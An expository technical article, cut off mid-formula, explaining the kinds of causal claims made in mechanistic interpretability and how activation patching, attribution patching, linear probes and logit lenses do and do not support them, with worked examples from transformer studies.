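# Formal criteria for causal claims about neural network internals

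## What a claim about a network's internals says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Most of its findings are causal claims. A researcher may report that one part of a language model moves a name from one place in a sentence to another, that a few dozen parts together perform a grammatical task, or that a network has learned a recognisable algorithm. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people outside the field care about it because many researchers hope such knowledge will help to detect and control dangerous behaviour that testing from the outside misses. The survey leaves open whether current methods are good enough for that.

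Claims about a network's internals differ a good deal in what they assert, and the differences are hard to see from the vocabulary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that words like "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers, which makes the results hard to compare. Distinguishing the claims requires some knowledge of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and the subject of most of this research.

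### Layers that add to a shared vector

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position on one input is a state.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head gathers information from the states at earlier positions (and its own) and writes a weighted mixture into the current one. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and passes the state through a non-linear function. Heads, MLP blocks and the single neurons inside them all count as components. No component replaces the state; each one adds to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$,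 the update is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Substituting each update into the next one unrolls the whole computation into a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

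The state at any layer is the original token vector plus everything earlier components have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the output of a head in layer 2 is therefore still a term in the sum that a head in layer 9 reads, so the early head feeds the late one directly, whatever happens in the layers between. Much later work depends on this observation. Reading and writing both involve a matrix multiplication, and the product of the early head's writing matrix and the late head's reading matrix measures how well the two connect. Elhage and colleagues call these products "virtual weights".

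A transformer is better described as a directed graph than as a stack of layers. Its components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every component that comes later in the computation. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block, for a total of 156 components and more than 11,000 edges.

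The sum describes a finished run exactly, but it does not predict what happens when someone changes a state. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, adding a vector $v$ at layer 5 does not simply add $v$ to the state at layer 10, because the MLPs, attention heads and layer normalisation (a rescaling step omitted from the equations above) all respond non-linearly to the change. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) works out the case where two edges enter the same component and an experimenter alters their messages by small amounts $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. The joint effect on the output differs from the two separate effects added together by roughly $\Delta m_1^\top Q\, \Delta m_2$, where $Q$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure with respect to what the component reads. Unless that term is zero, no single number can measure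 how much one edge matters, because its effect depends on what the other edge carries.

A state also holds the output of many components at once, because what a component writes stays in the residual stream until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do little besides this cancelling. Models commonly have a single residual stream, but those in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) have several in parallel, so an experimenter has to name the stream as well as the layer.

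### Why networks suit causal study

An experimenter can read every internal value of a neural network, overwrite any of them, and run the network again on the same input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts networks in this respect with weather, brains and economies. A neuroscientist, for example, cannot show the same brain the same sentence twice under identical conditions, or set one neuron to a chosen value while leaving the rest alone.

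Repeated runs give exactly the same values only with some care. Computer arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that repeated runs on one device typically agree, while two types of chip may order their additions differently. The number of inputs that a server processes together can also matter. This is one reason commercial language models may give varying answers even with random sampling switched off, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes. For the experiments that follow, this variation is only a minor problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size largely did not affect the internal values on a prompt, and a researcher can remove most of the remaining variation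 by fixing the hardware, the numerical precision and the batch.

The formal language for such experiments comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the example of a small network with two hidden layers. The input $X$ determines the first hidden layer, $H_1 = f_1(X)$, which determines the second, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, which determines the output, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions, in the simplest case with a constant, and leaves the others unchanged. Overwriting $H_1$ with a value $h^*$ gives $Y = f_3(f_2(h^*))$, because the later layers are computed from the new value. Setting a head's output to zero and copying a state from one run into another are both interventions in this sense.

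A neural network's architecture already shows which neurons can affect which, whereas in most sciences finding this out is the hard part. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) remarks that intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so such interventions only recover the network's wiring. Geiger and colleagues concede that the low-level causal facts about a network are in an obvious sense already known, since the weights contain them all, but nobody can understand them in that form. Showing that an attention head has a causal effect on the output is therefore easy. The aim is a description much shorter than the weights that still correctly predicts the results of interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such a description a surrogate model and asks researchers to specify the causal questions it should answer, the form it may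 take, and the measure of its errors.

### Five claims about one sentence

After the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the sensible next word is "Juana", and a language model that has learned English will usually score "Juana" higher than "Kristi". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and they commonly make five different claims about how a network does it.

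The weakest is a claim of readability, that the answer, Juana, can be read from somewhere inside the network. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the state at, say, the last token in layer 8. A good probe shows that the state and the answer are correlated across the sentences tested, but not that the network uses the information. The Dead Salmons paper reports a probe on a copy of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The probe still predicted with some success whether film reviews were positive, although the network had learned nothing about films or reviews. The input contained the words, and even a network with random weights preserves some trace of them. The network also need not use information in the place where it is easiest to read. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, a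 cue from the prompt was best recovered from one early layer. The paper treats that as a fact about the recovery method, not as evidence of where the network uses the cue.

A claim of effect is the stronger claim that changing this value changes the output. Supporting it takes an intervention, such as setting one head's output to zero and watching the score of "Juana" fall. The claim has to specify the place, the replacement value, the inputs and the output measure, because a different choice of any of these can give a different answer. An effect may also not be specific to the behavior being studied. Erasing the entire state at the last token would spoil the answer to this sentence, but it would also spoil the answer to a sum or a geography question, so the damage isn't evidence of anything particular to names. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for refusals. If editing a layer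 changes how often a model refuses requests, the experiment supports "intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions", but not the claim that the layer is the refusal mechanism. A null result needs the same caution, because other components sometimes compensate when an experimenter removes one.

Researchers can get closer to a claim about names by comparing two runs. Let the base run be the sentence above and the source run be "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to", where the right answer is "Kristi". The inputs differ in a single name. The experimenter runs the base sentence, copies one state from the source run into it, and records how far the answer moves towards "Kristi". A shift supports a claim of transmission, meaning that the effect of the changed name passes through that state. To take invented numbers, suppose the logit of "Kristi" minus the logit of "Juana"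 is −3 in the base run and +3 in the source run, so swapping the whole input moves it by 6. If copying the last token's state at layer 8 brings the difference to +1, the copy has produced a shift of 4 out of the full 6.

The claim that a layer transmits an effect can also be uninformative. Copying the states at every position of a layer from the source run must reproduce the full change, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in that run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for any pair of inputs of equal length, whatever the task and however the network does it. "The effect passes through layer 8" would therefore be equally true of any other layer, and such a claim is informative only when it is about a smaller site, such as one position. The paper's example is a film review in two versions that differ in an adjective and a verb. At layer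 2, copying the state at either word moved the model's verdict about half as far as copying the whole layer.

A claim of sufficiency is that a collection of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas each claim so far has concerned a single place in the network. The parts form a circuit, a subgraph of the component graph. In Tan and colleagues' version of the test, each edge gets a 1 or a 0. Edges marked 1 carry their normal message, edges marked 0 carry the message from a run on an altered prompt, and the experimenter checks whether the network still does the task. For the name task in GPT-2 small, researchers have proposed a well-known circuit that is a small fraction of the whole graph. A circuit is sufficient only relative to a particular set of sentences and to the messages carried by the edges outside it. It may also not be unique, because networks often contain several routes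 that would each do the task alone, so two researchers can find different circuits that are both sufficient.

The strongest claim is that the network carries out a particular algorithm. For the name task, the natural candidate is to list the names, strike out any name that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of claim in mind when they compared their project to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A list of parts cannot establish it, because the same parts could be doing something else. Another procedure, "give the name that is not the subject of the last clause", gives the same answer on every sentence of the ordinary form. The two differ on "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana was hungry. Kristi gave it to", where the second procedure still gives "Juana" but the strike-out rule gives no answer because both names occur twice.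 A forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, reports that GPT-2 succeeds when the recipient's name is repeated. If that holds up, the strike-out rule at best describes what the network does on a limited set of sentences.

An algorithm also has intermediate results. The strike-out rule identifies the repeated name before it answers, so claiming that a network follows the rule implies that some internal state represents that name and that the rest of the network uses it as such. The theory of causal abstraction gives exact conditions for this, based on swapping internal states between runs and comparing the results with what the algorithm predicts.

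Swapping states may not be enough to show how a network computes its answer. Suppose a researcher copies states between many pairs of sentences and shows that the state at layer 5 fixes which name is repeated and the state at layer 9 fixes the answer. One network might get from the first state to the second by lowering the score of the repeated name, while another might look up the name that occurs once and raise its score. Both would pass the same swaps at those two layers. An operational account would tell them apart, because it describes what the components at each layer read from the stream, what they do with it and what they write back. The question is then which of the five claims a researcher can settle by looking at states and swapping them, and which also require a statement of the operations that lead from one state to the next.

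## What copying an activation between runs measures

Copying one state between the two mango sentences moved the answer 4 units out of a possible 6. That experiment is an example of activation patching, the usual way to test whether a place inside a network carries the effect of a change in the input. Other names for it are interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Researchers make different choices at nearly every step of the method, and those choices can reverse the conclusion about a component even when each experiment is sound.

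### The procedure and the recovery score

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead the network to different outputs.
2. Choose a site, such as the state at one layer and position, or the output of one attention head, MLP block or neuron.
3. Choose a metric $z$, a single number computed from the output. For the name task, take the logit of "Kristi" minus the logit of "Juana".
4. Choose a direction, that is, which input is the source and which is the base.
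5. Run the source input, record $z_{\text{source}}$ and save the value at the site.
6. Run the base input unaltered and record $z_{\text{base}}$.
7. Run the base input again, overwrite the site with the saved value, let all later components compute from it, and record $z_{\text{patched}}$.
8. Repeat for other sites and other pairs of inputs.

The recovery score expresses the result as a fraction of the change that swapping the whole input would produce:

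$$R = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}}.$$

With the invented numbers from the mango example, $R = (1-(-3))/(3-(-3)) \approx 0.67$. A score of 0 means the copy didn't change $z$, and a score of 1 means it moved $z$ as far as the new input would have.

$R$ can fall outside that range, because a copy can push the answer the wrong way or carry it past the source run's value. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, reports the raw score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* clips it to between 0 and 1, because the paper's confidence intervals need a bounded quantity. Clipping can distort the average. If half the input pairs score 0.7 and half score 1.3, the average falls from 1 to 0.85. The intervals are still useful, since most patching studies report an average without one. The paper's simplest bound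 requires $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ input pairs for a margin of $\varepsilon$ at confidence $1-\delta$, so a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 pairs.

### The score as a share of the total effect

The recovery score is older than neural network interpretability. Epidemiologists use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin that has its own effect on the disease. The total effect is the difference in outcome between giving and withholding the drug. The natural indirect effect is the change from the untreated outcome when patients don't get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have on it. The natural direct effect is the change from the untreated outcome when patients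 get the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have without it.

The input corresponds to the drug and the site to the aspirin. The total effect is $z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}$, the indirect effect is $z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}$, and $R$ is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. A doctor can't normally measure the indirect effect for one patient, because the patient would have to be both treated and untreated, but we can measure it in a network with three runs (source, base and patched).

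Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The researchers then kept "nurse" in the input but set chosen neurons to the values they take when the input contains "man" instead. In a related experiment on pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them.

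In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They made the base run by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, then restored one state at a time from the run without noise. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They took this as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

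A patched head changes everything downstream of it, so neither experiment shows which route the effect takes. Path patching, which appeared in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that proposed the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, does show this. The experimenter runs the base input with one head, the sender, set to its source value and every other head frozen at its base value, and saves what a chosen later component, the receiver, would compute. The experimenter then runs the base input again, changing only the receiver to its saved value. Any change in the output is due to the effect that travels from sender to receiver without passing through another head.

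Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of paths. In a two-layer network where each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$, and $x$ appears four times, once per path. To test the claim that layer 1 ignores what layer 0 wrote, the experimenter replaces only the $x$ in the $f_0(x)$ term inside $f_1$ with another input and checks that the output does not change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that this method finds which parts matter, not what they compute.

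Some papers use "direct" and "indirect" for a different distinction. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines a component's direct effect as what its output contributes to the final state without passing through later layers, and its indirect effect as what it contributes through those layers. In the terms used here, both are parts of the indirect effect, because both pass through the component.

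### Why the direction matters

Suppose two sites, A and B, both hold 1 on one input and 0 on the other, the output depends on them through a simple rule, and an experimenter patches only A.

| Output | Copy A = 0 into the run with ones | Copy A = 1 into the run with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | stays at 1, so $R = 0$ | rises to 1, so $R = 1$ |
| A AND B | falls to 0, so $R = 1$ | stays at 0, so $R = 0$ |

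Within each row, the network, the site and the pair of inputs stay the same, but the measured effect of A changes from zero to the full difference in output. Copying the value 0 into A tests whether A is necessary for the output while B stays at 1. Copying the value 1 into A tests whether A is sufficient to produce the output while B stays at 0. Each result holds only for the values that the rest of the network has in the base run.

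Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the same two rules to warn researchers against treating the directions as symmetric. They use the common names "denoising" for copying from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that lacks it, and "noising" for the reverse.

Pearl's paper gives the exact relation between the two scores. Call the inputs 0 and 1, and write $R_{1\to 0}$ for the score when the value from run 1 is copied into run 0. As a share of the total effect, the indirect effect of changing the input from 0 to 1 is $R_{1\to 0}$, and the direct effect is $1 - R_{0\to 1}$. The two scores are therefore equal only if the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, as they must in a linear system. In the OR case they add up to twice the total, and in the AND case to zero. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects on gender bias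 in GPT-2 did roughly add up to the total, which they called surprising for a non-linear model. This is an empirical result about one behaviour, so studies of other behaviours need to check whether it holds there.

Both patterns occur in trained networks. An OR arises from backup attention heads, which do little until an experimenter disables another head and then take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that the backup restores about 0.7 of what the lost head contributed, so noising the original head would show only the remaining 0.3. An AND arises when one component needs the output of another. In their made-up example, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron fires when both words are present there. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and the word vectors. Denoising picks out only the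 neuron, because its saved value already reflects everything upstream and so is enough to restore the answer.

A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore systematically miss parts. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), for models that score other models' answers, offers both directions but uses noising by default, so backup components are easy to overlook. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the asymmetry to classify connections. It builds one circuit by each method and labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. These labels are less reliable when the search tests connections one at a time and leaves each rejected one altered. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that denoising may then discard the first connection in an AND pair and keep the second. Noising finds both, so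 the second is mislabeled as additive.

Removing a component measures something different from patching it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the effect of a patch depends on how much the site's value differs between the two runs, while the effect of a removal depends on how large the value is in the base run. Without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other. For example, if several sites each carry enough information to flip the answer, patching any one of them flips it, but deleting any one of them has no effect.

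### How the metric and the input pair change the verdict

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated published experiments with one choice changed at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. Two heads in GPT-2 small push against the correct name in the name task. Measuring the effect by logit difference detected both heads, but measuring it by probability detected only one. Detection by probability required a drop of at least 0.027, and no patch could lower the correct name's probability by more than 0.03 because it was only 0.03 in the base run.

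More generally, probability responds unevenly to what components add. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and a logit is close to a linear readout of it.

The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that merely damages the network pulls the two logits together. In the mango example, damage that left "Juana" and "Kristi" with equal logits would move $z$ from −3 to 0 and give a recovery score of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately shows the problem, because the logit for "Juana" would have fallen while the logit for "Kristi" had not risen.

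Patching can only trace what differs between the two runs, so the choice of inputs determines what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the base prompt. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre traces the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation traces the language of the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions, so it runs one set of patches with a changed answer symbol and another with changed answer content. In the name task, Zhang and Nanda first changed only the second mention of the repeated name, and most of their tests missed two or more of the three heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When they changed the first mentions of both names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three heads.

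The result also depends on how the experimenter alters the input. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment of Meng and colleagues, swapping in a different landmark instead of adding random noise, and the peak in the middle MLP layers nearly vanished. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping tokens did. They suspect that noise puts the network in conditions that did not occur in training, and results on the name task give some support to this. Restoring the outputs of a few heads that steer the network away from the repeated name gave a recovery score of 1.04 after a swap of names, but 0.49 after noise. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping tokens gave the sharper peaks.

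*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) sensibly recommends using several sets of prompts and reporting how much the outcome varies between them. The variation is more useful than the average, because an average over varied prompts can combine the effects of different mechanisms.

### Effects that do not add up

Researchers usually patch components one at a time and then treat those with high scores as a group. This can fail, as the OR and AND rules show. Copying A and B together into the run with zeros raises the output by 1 under either rule, but their separate effects sum to 2 under OR and 0 under AND. The interaction, which is the joint effect minus that sum, is −1 under OR and +1 under AND.

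*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) extends this to any number of components and shows that every subset of two or more can have its own interaction term, which does not appear in the single scores. Ten heads have 1,013 such subsets, so measuring them all is rarely practical. The paper reports such interactions in the name-task circuit of GPT-2 small.

The gap between joint and separate effects varies in size. In the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues, the sum of the separate effects of all heads differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. Zhang and Nanda found a much larger gap for factual recall. When they restored a window of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once, the highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A sharp peak from restoring a window of layers therefore measures their combined effect, and each layer may have little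 effect on its own.

### Estimating patches from a gradient

Each patch needs its own run of the network, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes of models that control robots. In GPT-2 small, patching every head at every position of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs for one pair of inputs. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces them with an estimate. Let $a$ be the value at a site in the base run, $a+\delta$ its value in the source run, and $M$ the metric as a function of that value. The patch changes the metric by $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, and the estimate is

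$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

the slope of the metric at the base value times the distance the site moves. One backward pass gives the slope at every site. By the count in the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover the whole network. Dividing $\hat\Delta$ by $z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}$ gives an estimate of $R$.

The estimate is exact if the metric is linear between the two values, and it is poor when the slope at the start is far from the average slope between them. Suppose the metric is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-a})$ and a patch moves $a$ from −4 to 4. The true change is 0.96, but the estimate is only 0.14 because the curve is almost flat at −4.

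Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out where such errors come from in practice. A second-order expansion splits the error into two parts,

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the site. Earlier repairs had looked for the curvature at the patched component itself, for example in a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole path from the site to the output, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Using the local figure as a correction gave errors above 750%. The trouble lies mostly in how the later layers respond to the change.

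Computing the leading error term takes only one more backward pass for each component. Zhang and Wang use the term's size relative to $\hat\Delta$ to flag estimates that may be unreliable. In one model, Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. They also add the term to $\hat\Delta$ to correct the estimate. In the logistic example, this raises it from 0.14 to 0.69, much closer to 0.96.

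The correction has its own failure. If the patch moves $a$ from −4 all the way to 12, the true change is 0.98 and the corrected estimate is 2.46, because the curvature at the starting point does not last. The remedy is to divide the move into several steps and correct each one. Zhang and Wang measured error on the five components with the largest true effects, relative to the range of true effects:

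| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The second row shows the overshoot in a real network. In the last row, the error stays near half the range regardless of the approximation method, so a researcher studying factual recall would do better to patch the important sites exactly. Elsewhere, the improvement from correction can determine whether a researcher notices a component. For example, one head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after correction.

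Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effects of patching one site at a time. The joint effect of patching sites $i$ and $j$ also includes a term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which corresponds to the cross term that Tan and colleagues derived for two edges. Zhang and Wang omit this term because computing it for $n$ components takes on the order of $n^2$ more passes.

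## What the state at one layer can show

Much of the published evidence about residual-stream states involves no patching. A researcher may train a probe that decodes some variable from a state, or multiply a middle-layer state by the unembedding matrix and find that it already favours the right answer. Both findings are consistent with more explanations of the network than they seem to be, and so is a successful patch of a whole state.

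### Decoding a variable

A linear probe predicts a variable $f$ from a state $h$ as $\hat f = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fit to examples. The fit uses only the layers up to the probed site. Replacing every later layer with one that ignores $f$ would not change the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy can't be evidence about what the later layers do.

To close a string such as "([{" correctly, a network must track which open bracket came last. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on such strings and found that probes could also decode how deeply nested each position was. Removing the depth probe's directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant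 pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. However, interventions on the vectors that determine attention weights showed that the same directions play some part in setting those weights. The removal experiment therefore shows only that the network can do without the directions in the residual stream.

A failed intervention can also be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, and derived how much weight a probe puts on each independent axis of variation in the states:

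$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between $f$ and the state's coordinate along axis $v$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of that coordinate, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is an optional penalty on large weights. An axis unrelated to $f$ still has a small covariance with it by chance. Without the penalty, the axis's weight is typically about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$. With 10,000 examples and $\sigma_f = 1$, the weight is about 0.01 for an axis with a standard deviation of 1, and about 10 for an axis with a standard deviation of 0.001. The probe's direction therefore lies mostly along axes on which the state hardly varies, and copying a state's component along it changes almost nothing.

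Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people, because earlier work had shown that the model has a usable direction for birth year. The probe without a penalty fitted the years best, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised probe. They copied the component along each probe's direction from one person's run into another's and compared the predicted decade with the source person's decade. Copying along the unpenalised direction left a squared error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. Copying along the penalised direction cut it to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of interventions cut it to 6.4. They fitted and scored the probes on the same people, which favours the unpenalised one, but the pattern also held in a small transformer where the data covered every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. So if copying along a probe's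 direction has no effect, the network may still be using the variable along another direction in the same state.

### The base-digit study

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task for which the candidate intermediate results are known in advance. The prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30, and a digit position $D$, counted from 0 on the right. The network must report that digit of $N$ written in base $B$, which is

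$$\left\lfloor N/B^D \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N=500$, $B=7$ and $D=2$, the first step is $7^2=49$. The second is $500/49\approx 10.2$, which rounds down to 10, and the third is the remainder of 10 divided by 7, which is 3. Three 10-layer transformers, trained from different random starting weights, gave the exact answer on 99.83% of prompts whose combination of $N$ and $B$ did not appear in their training data.

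From the probe results, the network appears to follow the formula. At the position of the $D$ token, a probe recovered $B^D$ at layer 0 with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 1.00, and both the quotient and the rounded quotient at layer 2 with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The final answer was easiest to decode at an output position in layer 9, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. A linear formula in $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 to 0.50, so these quantities were not just simple functions of the prompt. However, probes on the same networks before training also recovered the intermediate quantities, in some cases nearly as well, which is a reason for caution.

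Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions use information at the $D$ position. The $D$ token comes after $N$ and $B$, so its state can carry information about all three, and the output positions can read that state only through attention. Blocking that attention in every layer reduced accuracy to 32.1%, and blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced it to 35.1%. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 (99.75%) or only in layer 0 had almost no effect. The most important reading thus happens in layer 1, before the quotient is easiest to decode. This difference in timing isn't decisive, because the quotient was already quite decodable early on.

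In a stronger test, the researchers picked three source prompts with different answers for each prompt, one that differed only in $N$, one only in $B$ and one only in $D$. They then replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ position, in every layer, with the corresponding vectors from the source run. An output position that relied on a quotient from the $D$ position should respond to all three changes, since the quotient depends on all three numbers.

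| Source prompt differs in | Keeps its own answer | Switches to the source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries the digit position and not the quotient, even though a probe can read the quotient from the states that the route draws on. The patches would miss a quotient that the network keeps only as a backup, because they left the output positions free to read $N$ and $B$ from their own tokens. A search for a small sufficient set of attention connections makes this gap less likely to matter. It kept about a fifth of the connections and 93.4% accuracy. In the resulting circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel to the output positions by mostly separate routes. Darade and Thorat did not work out what the output positions do with the three numbers, and they leave open the possibility that the network evaluates something like the formula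 there.

### Reading a state as a prediction

The state at the last position becomes a prediction when the network normalises it and multiplies it by its final matrix, $W_U$. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 forum post, to apply the same step to states from earlier layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

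The logit lens gives exactly what the network would predict if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing at that position. In GPT-2, these predictions often make sense and get close to the final one well before the last layer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" only at later ones.

If the lens at layer 8 of the mango sentence ranked "Juana" first, the finding would support a claim about a network that stops at layer 8. The full network's later layers often change the top guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 60% to 80% of the top guesses in early layers differ from the final layer's. The top guesses in early layers are mostly very common words, as one would expect when the network has processed little of the context.

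The lens can also miss information that the network uses. In nostalgebraist's example, the text contrasts two senses of "plasma" and stops just before the word would appear again in a repeated phrase. GPT-2 predicts it correctly, but the lens ranks it low until the last few layers, although the network must have kept the earlier "plasma" in some form to copy it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$, and earlier layers may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. In an extreme case from the original post, each layer rotates the state before doing anything else, and later layers compensate. The network would compute the same thing, but the lens would return nonsense. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes that for any positive scaling of the residual stream at a layer, some network computes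 the same function with the rescaled states. The lens output therefore depends partly on the coordinates a network happens to use.

Two refinements try to correct for the coordinates. The tuned lens trains a linear map and an offset for each layer so that the result matches the network's final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it after the plain lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Since it is a trained readout, it shares the weakness of a probe, and can pick up anything in the state that goes along with the final answer. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies the state by

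$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

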